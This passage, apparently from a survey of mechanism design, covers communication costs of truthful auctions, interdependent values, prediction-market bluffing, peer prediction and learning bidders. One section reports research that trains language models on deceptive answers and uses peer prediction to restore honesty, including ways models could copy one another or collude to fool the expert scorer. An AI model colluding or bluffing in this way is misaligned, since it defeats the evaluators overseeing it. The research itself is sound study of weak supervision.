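Each cost is at least as high as the one above it. A designer can get from the top row to the middle one by finding the outcome first and working out the payments in extra rounds. This preserves ex-post equilibrium, which assumes that the others answer according to their types, so nothing a participant says in the early rounds changes the others' later answers. But it can destroy dominance, because a rival who has heard the early rounds can choose his answers in the payment rounds to reward or punish what he heard, much as in the serial second-price auction.

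Working out the payments can take far more communication than finding the outcome. In one of Rubinstein and colleagues' examples, Bob holds a string of n bits and doesn't care which outcome is chosen. There are n + 1 numbered outcomes, and Alice can accept only two neighbouring ones, i and i + 1. Bob's i-th bit helps decide which of them she gets. Finding the outcome takes few bits, because Alice names her position and Bob replies. But to keep her honest, the prices of outcomes i and i + 1 must differ by about 2^i if Bob's i-th bit is 1 and by almost nothing if it is 0. Together, the prices encode his whole string. When n is a million, a few dozen bits settle the outcome, while an ex-post procedure needs a number of bits proportional to n.

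### Two auctions at once

Moving from ex-post equilibrium to dominance can increase the communication required by just as much. Rubinstein and colleagues looked for a rule under which, in every short procedure, Bob learns something about Alice's type while he can still choose between a reply that is good for her and one that is bad.

Alice and Bob must split m items into equal halves. Alice cares about only one possible split. She values one half of it at 4, the other half at 1 and any other set of that size at 0. For every possible split, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The rule maximises their total value by giving Bob the half he wants from Alice's split and giving Alice the other half. Alice can name her split without saying which half she prefers, and Bob then picks. Truthful reporting is dominant here because Alice would get a half she values at 0 if she named a different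 split.

Now let them hold two such auctions at once, with separate items, and add up the values. Bob can adopt the following plan.

| Splits that Alice names | What Bob leaves her | Her total value |
|---|---|---|
| Her true split in both auctions | The half she likes less in each | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Her true split in the first, a false one in the second | Her favourite half in the first, a worthless half in the second | 4 + 0 = 4 |

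A bidder can now gain by lying. Holding the auctions one after the other doesn't prevent this, because Bob can base his choice in the later auction on what Alice said in the earlier one.

With 30 items in each of the two auctions, Alice needs 27 bits to name each split and Bob needs one bit for each reply, so 56 bits are enough for an ex-post equilibrium. Reporting Bob's full type takes about 155 million bits, one for every split in each auction. That number grows roughly as fast as 2^m, where m is the number of items in each auction, and Rubinstein and colleagues prove that the number of bits needed by any procedure with dominant strategies grows at roughly the same rate.

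The proof shows that a short procedure cannot work. If Bob has said little, then for most pairs of splits all four combinations of his replies are still possible. Alice cannot safely send a message that distinguishes her true pair from another pair with one split in common, because Bob could use the plan in the table. But the auctioneer has to know her splits to apply the rule, so Bob must reveal nearly everything first. Payments do not solve this. In a version of the rule that allows them, Alice may also be a type that values nothing and would say whatever paid best, so payments to her cannot vary with what she says.

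Keeping truthfulness dominant increases the required communication at most exponentially. If a procedure uses at most c bits, its tree has at most about 2^c endpoints, and participants can submit complete plans for the whole tree at once. Ex-post equilibrium and dominance coincide in a simultaneous procedure, and an earlier result by Ronald Fadel and Ilya Segal shows that payments then add little communication.

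### The gap in familiar auctions

Rubinstein and colleagues designed their rules to show this problem, but Dobzinski and colleagues also find it in two kinds of auction that computer scientists had considered easy.

One is the sale of m identical items to bidders with decreasing marginal values, where each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. With two bidders, the auctioneer can find the best division by binary search, which takes about twenty steps for a million items. At each step she proposes a split and asks what one more item would be worth to Alice and what Bob's last item is worth to him. Alice should get more items only if her answer is higher. Each bidder then pays the value the other loses because that bidder takes part, known as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment. Truthful reporting is an ex-post equilibrium, and the number of bits is polynomial in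 log m.

To make truthful reporting dominant, the bidders must send at least on the order of m log m bits, which is about as long as a full report. This follows from the earlier result that if Bob can get three items after either of two messages, he must pay the same price for them in both cases. Alice therefore cannot send the same opening message for a valuation under which he would pay 5 and one under which he would pay 9, so her opening message must already determine the price of three items. Dobzinski and colleagues construct valuations for which the same argument applies to almost every number of items, so anyone could reconstruct Alice's whole valuation from her opening message and a few extra numbers.

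The other kind of auction sells different items to bidders with *gross-substitutes* valuations, which means that raising the prices of some items never makes a bidder give up an item whose price has stayed the same. An ex-post procedure can find the best allocation with a number of bits polynomial in m, but a dominant-strategy procedure needs a number exponential in m, even for two bidders.

### Results settled by the opening message

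Dobzinski and colleagues also describe the form that procedures with dominant strategies must take when bidders may value bundles in any way, as long as extra items never make a bundle worse. They call these procedures *semi-simultaneous*. When a bidder first says anything informative, she in effect chooses from a fixed price list or postpones her choice. For any given messages from the others at that moment, at most one of her possible messages can leave her result open. If she sends any other message, every bundle she could win is one she could have secured for certain, alone or as part of a larger one, at the lowest price still available.

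An ascending auction for all the items as a single lot has this form, because at each price a bidder either drops out, which fixes her result, or stays in, which leaves it undecided.

When valuations are more restricted, a later round can do more. In another example from Dobzinski and colleagues, the auctioneer divides the items into two groups, and Alice can win only from one and Bob only from the other. Alice's value for one item in Bob's group encodes a pair of items in that group, and Bob gets whichever of the two he prefers. Bob's value for an item in Alice's group determines her pair in the same way. They send these values simultaneously, and then each chooses an item. Truthful reporting is dominant because neither can change the other's pair after hearing anything. This takes on the order of log m bits, whereas a single simultaneous round would take at least m log m. A later round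 can therefore greatly reduce communication and keep truthfulness dominant if it asks agents to choose from options that are already fixed.

### Accepting less than the best allocation

A designer may be able to avoid the extra communication by accepting a slightly worse allocation, which works well for identical items with decreasing marginal values. Suppose two bidders compete for a million items, and the auctioneer wants at least 99% of the highest possible total value. Under Dobzinski and colleagues' method, the auctioneer groups the items into 400 blocks of 2,500, and each bidder submits a sealed report of her value for every number of blocks. The auctioneer then picks the best division into whole blocks and charges VCG payments. Rounding to whole blocks takes away at most 1% of the largest winner's items, which lowers her value by at most 1% because marginal values decrease. Each bidder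 reports 400 numbers instead of a million, and truthful reporting is dominant.

Dobzinski and colleagues left open whether something similar could work for gross substitutes. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, proved it cannot. The table gives the factor by which the total value may fall short of the best possible when bidders send at most 2^γ bits. For messages of polynomial length, γ is proportional to log m.

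| Valuations | Smallest shortfall factor that a deterministic procedure with dominant strategies can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | At least on the order of (m/γ)^(1/7) |
| XOS: the bidder has several lists of item values and uses the one that gives a bundle the highest total | At least on the order of (m/γ)^(1/5) |
| Any valuation for which extra items do no harm | On the order of m/γ |

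The bound for gross substitutes grows slowly, doubling only when m/γ becomes 128 times larger. But it grows without limit, whereas an ex-post procedure finds the exact optimum with messages of polynomial length.

In each group of bidders in the proof, one bidder places a high value on a particular set of items, but no bidder can tell which of her exponentially many candidate sets it is. A short simultaneous message cannot cover them all, so the auctioneer cannot identify the right bidder. One more round would solve this if everyone were honest, because the auctioneer could name the set and ask who wants it. But when the procedure must give bidders dominant strategies, the extra round adds little. Qiu explains that a procedure can protect a bidder from hostile reactions in only two ways. It can guarantee her a good result whatever the others do next, or it can make the others commit before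 they hear her message. Either way, the opening messages must carry most of the information.

For unrestricted valuations, the bound in the table is exact, because a procedure from 2024 achieves it. That procedure is also the best deterministic one known for ex-post equilibrium, so nobody has yet shown that giving up dominance would improve the allocation in that setting. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) notes that researchers have proved gaps between short procedures with dominant strategies and short procedures that ignore incentives. For ex-post equilibrium, according to Qiu, they have proved such gaps only in restricted settings.

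An auctioneer can do better by choosing at random among procedures that each make truthful reporting dominant. For unrestricted valuations, this reduces the shortfall factor to the order of √m, the best that short procedures can do even if they ignore incentives. But Qiu shows that even random procedures need exponentially many bits to guarantee 99.99% of the best total for two bidders with a simple kind of gross-substitutes valuation. About 62% is possible with short messages for two bidders with any *submodular* valuations, under which an item adds less value the more a bidder already has.

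### Two bidders with rich valuations

The gap in communication between ex-post equilibrium and dominance is much smaller in some two-bidder auctions. Dobzinski proves in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2018) that if the bidders' valuations can vary widely enough, any ex-post procedure can be converted into one with dominant strategies with only a polynomial increase in communication. The result covers unrestricted and XOS valuations, among others.

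In any truthful auction, Bob in effect faces a menu that prices each bundle and depends only on Alice's valuation, and he receives a bundle that is best for him at those prices. Dobzinski shows that when valuations are rich, a short ex-post procedure can involve only a limited number of menus. Alice can therefore identify Bob's menu in a short message before she hears anything from him.

This result does not apply to gross substitutes valuations because they are less rich. Under VCG payments, Bob's price for a bundle is Alice's value for all the items minus her value for the items left over, so his complete menu reveals her whole valuation. There are so many possible menus that identifying one takes exponentially many bits. An ex-post procedure can find Bob's best bundle without identifying the menu. If bidders could have a wider range of valuations, they would have more ways to deviate,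 and the same procedure would no longer be truthful even in the ex-post sense. Rich valuations narrow the gap partly because they increase the communication that ex-post equilibrium requires.

The result does not extend to three bidders. Dobzinski and colleagues give an example in which Bob's value for an item identifies a bundle, and Alice wins the item, for free, only if Charlie's value for that bundle is low enough. Similar rules decide what Bob and Charlie win. No bidder's report affects what that bidder wins, so truthful reporting is an ex-post equilibrium, and it takes a number of bits proportional to m. But after a short opening round, whether Alice wins is still undecided, and Bob and Charlie can plan to let her win if she sends one message but not if she sends another. Making truthful reporting dominant therefore takes exponentially many bits.

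### Public messages and private channels

Like Qiu, Dobzinski and colleagues use the *blackboard model*, in which everyone sees every message. This makes hostile plans as easy as possible, because a rival can react to anything the others say. If bidders instead sent their messages privately to the organiser, a rival could react only to what it could infer from the organiser's questions.

It is unclear how much communication private channels would save. Dobzinski and colleagues knew of only one case in which they help, a 2003 auction by Yair Bartal, Rica Gonen and Noam Nisan that sells several copies of each good. Truthful reporting can be dominant in that auction with private channels but not with public messages. The impossibility results for gross substitutes leave open whether private channels would allow short procedures with dominant strategies.

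For the pair of simultaneous auctions, however, the exponential gap remains even if the organiser can hide messages. Rubinstein and colleagues show that any procedure with dominant strategies for these auctions can be made completely public with at most twice as much communication.

Private channels also make it easier for the organiser to cheat unnoticed. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) models this risk by letting the auctioneer break the announced rules whenever no buyer can detect it.

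## When the reporter learns from what others reveal

The guarantees described so far assume private values, so others' messages cannot change a participant's own valuation. That assumption may fail when an AI system grades an essay, forecasts an election or estimates a painting's sale price, because another participant's message may be evidence about what the system has to report.

### Values that depend on what others know

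Suppose Ann and Bob are bidding for a painting. Each has a private estimate of its worth, called a *signal*, and would value it at their own signal plus half of the other's. If Ann's signal is 10 and Bob's is 6, the painting is worth 13 to Ann and 11 to Bob. The bidder with the higher signal also has the higher value, so the auctioneer asks for sealed reports of the signals and sells to whoever reports the higher one.

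The winner pays 1.5 times the loser's report, which is what the painting would be worth to her if her signal were equal to the loser's. Here Ann pays 9 and earns 4. In general, if Ann's signal is a and Bob truthfully reports b, winning earns her (a + b/2) − 1.5b = a − b. This is positive exactly when her signal is higher than Bob's, so by reporting truthfully she wins exactly when winning is profitable. The same holds for Bob, so truthful reporting is an ex-post equilibrium.

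Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy. Suppose Bob always overstates his signal by 4. If his signal is 5, he reports 9, and a truthful Ann wins and pays 13.5 for a painting worth 12.5 to her. Now suppose he always understates his signal by 4. If his signal is 15, he reports 11, and a truthful Ann loses the auction, although by reporting 12 she could have bought a painting worth 17.5 to her for 16.5.

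| How Bob reports | Ann's best report if her signal is 10 |
|---|---|
| Truthfully | 10 |
| 4 too high | 8 |
| 4 too low | 12 |

Dominance fails in this auction even though there is only a single sealed round, in which nobody sees or reacts to anything. It fails because the price depends on what Bob says, while the painting's worth to Ann depends on what he knows. It therefore matters to Ann whether a report of 9 is a lie or the truth from a different type of Bob, which it wouldn't with private values. A different price would not help, because whether she wants to buy at any given price still depends on Bob's true signal. Unless the auctioneer ignores what Ann reports, ex-post equilibrium is the most to hope for.

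An ascending clock can reach the same result. Each bidder stays in until the price reaches 1.5 times their own signal. If Bob leaves at 9, Ann can infer that his signal is 6 and that the painting is worth 13 to her. But her inference is correct only if Bob followed the prescribed strategy.

Chung and Ely also show that generalised Vickrey auctions of this kind have many equilibria, and that in many of them the item goes to the wrong bidder. In the example, suppose no signal can exceed 20, Bob always reports 20 and Ann always reports 0. Ann could win only by paying 30, the most the painting could be worth to her, and Bob gets it for nothing. Neither can gain by changing strategy, even when Ann's signal is much higher than Bob's. Chung and Ely also give conditions under which repeatedly eliminating inferior strategies leaves only the efficient result.

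### Information with several parts

The auction above works because a single number sums up what each bidder knows. Bikhchandani explains why one number may not be enough. Suppose the painting's value to Ann is the amount she likes it plus her estimate of its resale price. Bob doesn't care how much she likes it, but her estimate matters to him.

Suppose Bob's value for the painting is his own signal of 7 plus half of Ann's estimate. Ann might have a liking of 6 and an estimate of 4, or a liking of 2 and an estimate of 8. The painting is worth 10 to her in both cases, but it is worth 9 to Bob in the first and 11 in the second, so an efficient auctioneer would have to sell to Ann in the first case and to Bob in the second. Since Ann's preferences are the same in both, she would give whichever answer got her the better deal. At a price of exactly 10 she would be indifferent, but if her estimate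 were 9 instead of 8, she would strictly prefer to buy at 10 and would report a liking of 6 and an estimate of 4 to win.

Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) prove a much more general limit in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*. They consider rules with no random choices and unrestricted payments, where participants' signals have several dimensions and their values depend on one another's signals. For generic valuations, meaning all but exceptional cases, truth can be an ex-post equilibrium only if the rule is constant, which means it chooses the same outcome whatever anyone reports.

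The proof compares how the parts of a signal trade off for different people. For Ann, liking the item one unit more makes up for a resale estimate that is one unit lower, but for Bob, Ann's liking doesn't make up for any drop in the estimate. Jehiel and colleagues show that a non-constant rule requires certain trade-offs like these to be the same for everyone, and with generic valuations they are not.

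Offering Ann the painting at a fixed price of 10, and leaving it unsold if she declines, is not a constant rule, yet she has no reason to lie. The theorem doesn't apply here because Bob doesn't care whether Ann gets the painting or nobody does, and the theorem assumes generic valuations, which exclude such indifference. It applies more directly to shared decisions, such as which policy to adopt, where everyone has a stake in every option. A language model that advises on such a decision will usually know more than one relevant thing.

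*Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) examines a weaker standard than ex-post equilibrium, in which each strategy has to be best only given the information that the procedure reveals. It gives an example where this standard can be met but ex-post equilibrium is not possible. A designer who relies on the weaker standard has to control disclosure carefully, because truthful reporting may stop being best once a participant learns more.

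### Forecasts made in turn

A forecaster reports a belief rather than a value, and the designer can check the forecast against what happens. A *scoring rule* scores a forecaster according to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. It is *strictly proper* if reporting exactly what she believes gives her a higher expected score than any other report. Under the logarithmic rule, she scores log r if she gave probability r to what happened. If she thinks rain has a 70% chance, she expects −0.61 from reporting 70%, −0.69 from reporting 50% and −0.76 from reporting 90%.

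Robin Hanson extended this idea to groups with the *market scoring rule*. The organiser posts a starting estimate, and participants change it in turn. Each participant receives the score of her new estimate minus the score of the one she replaced. Someone who moves the chance of rain from 50% to 70% gains log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 if it rains and loses 0.51 if it doesn't. The score added for one estimate is subtracted from the next participant's payment, so the organiser pays only the last estimate's score minus the first's. With two outcomes and this scale, the organiser can lose at most 0.69 if the starting estimate is 50%.

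*Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines a truthful report as one that moves the estimate to the reporter's current belief. That belief includes whatever she has inferred from earlier reports, so the truthful report can change from round to round. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) shows that truthful reporting is always best on a trader's last move, because nothing others do afterwards affects her payment.

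But the guarantee doesn't make Bob's belief accurate. If an earlier trader has bluffed and Bob takes the bluff seriously, his honest forecast may be badly wrong. Truthful forecasting also isn't an ex-post equilibrium, because a forecaster who honestly says 70% would have preferred to say 90% if she had known what the others knew. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) makes the same criticism of existing markets. The paper's conditions for truthfulness include a fixed order, one report per participant and no other way to influence what later participants learn.

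### Why a forecaster who reports twice may bluff

Chen and colleagues study a market in which Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. In one example, each privately tosses a coin and forecasts whether both coins show heads. Suppose the coins are fair and the market's estimate starts at 1/4. If Alice reports truthfully, she moves the estimate to 1/2 if she has heads and to 0 if she has tails.

Suppose Bob believes Alice. If she has tails, she can still report 1/2. If Bob has heads, he then moves the estimate to 1, and Alice corrects it to 0. Under the logarithmic rule, her profit from correcting a forecast of 1 has no upper limit, so truthful reporting cannot be an equilibrium.

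Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium for the case where Alice can only tell the truth or pretend to have heads. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Bob knows this, so if he has heads and sees an estimate of 1/2, he raises it only to 3/4.

| What Alice does when she has tails | Her profit if Bob has heads | Her profit if Bob has tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
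| Reports 0 truthfully | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Reports 1/2, then corrects the estimate | 0.98 | −0.41 | 0.29 |

Whether Alice has a reason to bluff depends on how her signal and Bob's are related. In equilibrium, her last report reflects both signals, so the total expected profit for the two of them is fixed. She therefore does best by leaving Bob as little of it as possible.

Signals are *conditionally independent* if, once the outcome is known, one signal carries no further information about the other. In that case, Bob earns least when Alice reveals everything. Chen and colleagues give the example of customers judging whether a manufacturer used good materials. A product breaks within a month with probability 1% if the materials are good and 10% if they are poor. One customer's experience is evidence about the materials, and therefore about what another customer is likely to have seen.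 When Alice reports her experience, Bob has less new information to profit from. Truthful betting is then an equilibrium, and it is the only one if every signal is informative and different signals lead to different beliefs. The result extends to more traders and more rounds.

If the signals are *unconditionally independent*, as with the coins, knowing one doesn't help predict the other until the outcome is known. Bob then earns least when Alice reveals nothing. His heads alone would move the estimate from 1/4 to 1/2, but once he knows that Alice has heads, his coin determines the outcome. Truthful betting is not an equilibrium if each signal always adds information to the other. With unlimited rounds, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades.

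*The Structure of Signals* (2012) distinguishes between signals that are substitutes and signals that are complements. A reporter does better to speak before someone else reveals similar information when signals are substitutes, and to wait and combine them when they are complements.

Many real signals are neither conditionally nor unconditionally independent, so neither of Chen and colleagues' theorems applies to them. For example, the forecasts of two language models trained on much the same text are related before the outcome is known, and may remain related afterwards because the models share a mistake.

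Even when signals are conditionally independent, truthful reporting is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. Suppose Bob is a badly trained program that moves the estimate to 99% whenever Alice reports more than 50%. If Alice believes the chance is 30%, she can report 51% and then make a large profit by correcting Bob's estimate.

A reporter can still have an incentive to bluff when others know its policy. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) considers a case where Alice can commit in advance to a rule for what she reveals. Her best rule is also part of an equilibrium when she can't commit, apart from a negligible error. A forecasting program could therefore bluff at a publicly known rate and still have no reason to change its policy.

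The organiser can allow each forecaster only one report, but forecasters then can't update when they learn more. Chen and colleagues propose discounting the profits from later trades instead. Forecasters may still bluff, but in every equilibrium the market's estimate approaches the one their combined signals would justify, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially.

### Paying models to predict one another

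Scoring rules need an outcome to check reports against. If nobody can tell whether a model's answer is correct, the designer can compare it with other models' answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced this method, called *peer prediction*, in 2005. It rewards a participant according to how well its report predicts another participant's.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses the method to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer a question without seeing one another's answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert read receives the increase in log probability as its score.

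Suppose two models judge whether a proof is correct. Each is equally likely to lean privately towards yes or no, and their leanings match 80% of the time. The expert knows this and expects honest answers.

| What the first model does | Expected score if the second is honest | Expected score if the second always says the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 0.19 | −0.64 |
| Always says the opposite | −0.64 | 0.19 |

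Truthful reporting is an equilibrium, because honesty is the best reply to honesty. It is not a dominant strategy, because reversing every answer is the best reply to a model that does the same. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the models and experts agree on how likely each combination of private answers is, no equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff than the honest one. But another equilibrium may give the same expected payoff, as the table shows.

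Models trained on different data may not share such beliefs. Qiu and colleagues show that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models and experts and their beliefs are independent draws from the same population. To limit the possible gain from lying to a small amount ε, the pool has to grow slightly faster than 1/ε.

The scheme also depends on keeping answers private. If the second model could read the first one's answer, it could copy that answer, and the two would always agree. If the expert still expected 80% agreement, the copier would score 0.47 instead of 0.19. If the expert knew about the copying, the score would rise to 0.69, because one answer would predict the other perfectly. Reporting in rounds would thus reward copying, and the second answer would add no information.

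Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs and no reference answers. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well. In separate tests, such judges did worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

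These results are encouraging for cases where most answers are honest. In the training experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive. The theorems cover a single participant that departs from honesty, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. In the example, two models that both say yes to everything would score 0.47 until the expert noticed, and zero after that, because the expert would already expect a yes.

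A peer-prediction scheme can also fail when everyone acts alone. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language-model agents for research in economic theory, describes an attempt to design such a scheme for honest grading. The research method's own reviewer rejected the scheme. A grader's private opinion has to be statistically related to the report used to score the grader. Otherwise the opinion cannot help the grader's score, and always giving the same grade scores at least as well as grading honestly.

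Truth can be dominant if participants answer many similar questions. Yuqing Kong designed such a scheme in 2019. It pays two participants according to how strongly their answers are statistically related. The payment stays the same if one of them swaps every yes and no, so an honest participant loses nothing when the other does this. But each participant must treat all the questions alike and answer from its own information, so participants can't read one another's answers in this scheme either.

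### Reports that reveal new possibilities

A report may also mention something that another participant had never thought of. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, distinguish this unawareness from ordinary lack of information. A builder who doesn't know whether there is an unexploded bomb under a site can still estimate the risk, but only if the possibility has occurred to him. Nobody can ask him about it until somebody raises it.

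A sealed second-price auction gives participants no reason to share such discoveries. Suppose Ann values an item at 2. Bob thinks it is worth 1 to him, but he would value it at 3 if he knew about a use that only Ann has thought of. If she keeps quiet, she wins and earns 1. If she tells him, he wins and she earns nothing.

Pram and Schipper's alternative has at most three stages. Participants first report their types in as much detail as they can. A mediator then announces every consideration that anyone has mentioned, but not the values or costs attached to it. Participants fill in the missing details without changing what they have already said, and the last stage only confirms that nobody has more to add.

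They illustrate this in a shorter paper, *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025), with two contractors. The first knows of cost items a and b and reports 23 for a and 41 for b. The second knows of b and c and reports 38 for b and 29 for c. After the mediator announces that all three items matter, the first adds 16 for c and the second adds 19 for a. Their totals are now 80 and 86, so the first contractor should get the job.

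The final payments follow the VCG rule, except that a participant who is first to give the complete list of considerations, without a tie, gets an extra reward, which the others fund equally. The reward has to cover what she could lose by sharing what she knows. Suppose Ann values an item at 3, and Bob values it at 0 but would value it at 2 if she told him what she knew. If she doesn't tell him, she gets the item for nothing, and if she does, she pays 2. A reward equal to the increase in total value would be zero, because Ann gets the item either way and total value is 3 in both cases.

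Pram and Schipper therefore base the reward on the largest loss she could suffer from speaking, across all the types the others might report. This also protects her from hostile reactions. Bob can plan to bid more if she raises a new consideration, but the reward already covers the worst he could do. He can't react to the values she reports because the mediator doesn't announce them.

Under these payments, reporting everything truthfully is *conditionally dominant*, which means that at every point a participant reaches, it is her best way to continue whatever the others do, given the possibilities she can conceive of at that point. Ordinary dominance would require her to compare complete plans at the start, including plans for situations she cannot yet imagine.

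Participants have private values once they are all aware of the same considerations, but before then one participant's report can change another's valuation. Pram and Schipper avoid the usual impossibility results because participants can misreport their awareness only by hiding considerations, since they can't report one that has never occurred to them.

Participants may still regret taking part. Someone who suspects that others will raise things she hasn't thought of may stay away, because she would have to help pay for their discoveries. Pram and Schipper note in a supplementary appendix that their payments also reward considerations that affect nobody's valuation. That could be expensive with language models, which can easily produce long lists of such considerations.

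## Reporters that learn by repeated play

The guarantees described so far apply to a procedure that runs once and produces one outcome, even if it has several rounds. Automated bidders often repeat the same procedure. In online advertising, they may enter thousands of auctions an hour, each with its own bids, winner and price. What a bidder learns from one auction can change how it bids in the next.

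### How repetition turns sealed auctions into a staged game

Suppose Ann and Bob compete in a sealed second-price auction on Monday and in another on Tuesday. Ann values each item at 10 and Bob values each at 9. Truthful bidding is dominant in either auction alone. But they know Monday's result by Tuesday, so the two auctions together form a staged game. Bob can plan to bid 9 on Monday, then 0 on Tuesday if he won and 9 if he lost.

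| Ann's bids | Her profit on Monday | Her profit on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, then 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Bob also gains, because he gets Monday's item for free. Keeping the bids secret would not prevent this, since both know who won.

A budget can link the auctions even if bidders don't react to each other. Suppose an advertiser has 6 to spend, values each of two advertising slots at 10, and faces a rival bid of 6 for the first and 2 for the second. Truthful bidding wins the first slot, uses up the budget and earns 4. Skipping the first slot and buying the second earns 8. Advertisers with budgets therefore commonly multiply their values by a "pacing" factor before bidding. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) models this practice.

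Bob's plan requires foresight. Many learning algorithms don't look ahead and simply favour bids that would have done well in the past, but they too can fail to bid truthfully.

### Regret, and one step of learning

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the standard measure of how well such an algorithm does. Let u_t(b) be the profit that bid b would have earned in auction t against the bids the rivals actually made, and let b_t be the bid the algorithm chose. After n auctions, its *regret* is

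(1/n) × [max over b of Σ u_t(b) − Σ u_t(b_t)].

An algorithm's regret is the extra profit per auction it would have earned by using the best single bid throughout. The algorithm is *regret-minimising* if its regret tends to zero as the number of auctions, n, grows, whatever the rivals do. The comparison holds the rivals' bids fixed, as the dominance proof for a sealed auction does, so it leaves out any effect a different bid would have had on their later bids.

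Always choosing the bid with the best record can lead to high regret, since Hartline shows that any algorithm without randomness has high regret against some sequence of payoffs. The *multiplicative-weights* algorithm therefore gives each possible bid a weight and picks bids at random in proportion to their weights. In the version used in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024), all weights start at 1. After each auction, the algorithm multiplies each bid's weight by e^(ηu), where u is the profit that bid would have earned and η is the learning rate.

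Suppose a bidder values the item at 4 and can bid 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 20% at first. The learning rate is 0.1, the rival bids 2, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Bid | Profit it would have earned | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 18% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 1 on average | 1.105 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.221 | 22% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.221 | 22% |

The truthful bid of 4 has gained no weight relative to the bid of 3. The two would earn different amounts only if the rival bid 3. If the rival bids more than 4, every bid in the table earns zero and no weight changes. So the algorithm can learn that truthful bidding is best only if the rival's bids make the truthful bid earn more than the others.

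### Why the losing bidder stops learning

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan study two users who each tell a bidding program what an item is worth to them. The programs then compete in a long series of second-price auctions for identical items. Each program uses multiplicative weights and never bids above the value its user declared.

Suppose the declared values are 1 and 0.5. One might expect both programs to learn to bid truthfully, so that the first wins and pays 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this doesn't happen:

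1. For the low-value program, a bid of 0.5 always does at least as well as any lower bid, so its probability never falls. The program goes on bidding 0.5 in a fair share of auctions.
2. Against those bids, the high-value program does better by bidding above 0.5 than by bidding lower. Its lower bids soon become so rare that it makes only a limited number of them, however long the series lasts.
3. From then on, the low-value program loses whatever it bids. All its bids earn zero, so its weights stop changing while bids below 0.5 are still fairly likely.

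The high-value program eventually chooses evenly among bids above 0.5, since they all win at the same price. In simulations, it paid about 0.27 on average. Neither program has any regret in the long run, because the loser could have won only by paying more than its declared value. The low price is another effect of the second-price rule being bossy.

Kolumbus and Nisan found the same pattern in simulations with another standard algorithm and in a version of the auction that search engines use to sell advertising. They expect the seller to lose less when many advertisers compete, but they doubt the loss would always be small.

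### Overstating a value to one's own program

A user can exploit this by declaring a false value. Suppose Ann values the item at 0.4 and Bob declares his true value of 0.5. If Ann also declares her true value, her program almost always loses, but if she declares a value of 1, the programs behave as in the previous example and hers almost always wins.

| Value Ann declares | Average price her program pays | Her real profit per auction |
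|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Almost never wins | About 0 |
| 1 | About 0.27 | About 0.13 |
| Very high | Close to 0.25 | Close to 0.15 |

Ann gains even though Bob values the item more. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated this case over 50,000 auctions and found that she made a profit once she declared a value well above 0.5, and that her profit rose as she declared more. Declaring a higher value gives her program more bids above 0.5 to choose from, so it makes fewer low bids at the start. Bob's program then has fewer chances to learn that high bids are better, so its bids stay closer to an even spread between 0 and 0.5.

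This is consistent with the proof that the auction is strategy-proof. Ann's bid in any one auction still doesn't affect the price she pays in it. But the users now choose declarations instead of bids, and the rule that turns declarations into long-run outcomes is not strategy-proof, because Ann's declaration changes how Bob's program learns to bid.

Overstating isn't a dominant strategy for Ann either. If Bob declared more than 0.8 and Ann declared a very high value, she would win the item but pay more than 0.4 on average, and so lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria between the users and no natural way to predict which one they will reach.

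Truthful bidding is not dominant in a first-price auction, but users do best to tell their bidding programs their true values. The winner pays its own bid, so the high-value program has a reason to bid less. When its bid falls below 0.5, the low-value program starts to win and learns to bid more. *Mean-based* algorithms rarely choose a bid whose average past profit is clearly worse than another's. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the pattern of bids from such algorithms settles down, the high-value program almost always wins and pays roughly the lower declared value. The users therefore get the outcome of a truthful second-price auction, and overstating their values gains them nothing in the long run.

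This doesn't extend to every auction in which winners pay their bids. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated the sale of two advertising slots to two users with the same true value. One slot got twice as many clicks as the other. In equilibrium, one user declares as high a value as possible and the other declares about 54% of their true value. The seller gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both are truthful.

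### When a dominant strategy is strictly better

A companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), shows that users can gain by misreporting even when one action is strictly better than another in every case. The gain therefore doesn't require ties like those in a second-price auction, where truthful bidding often does only as well as other bids. In the paper's main example, Ann's payoffs are as follows.

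| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays top | 1 | 3 |
| Ann plays bottom | 2 | 4 |

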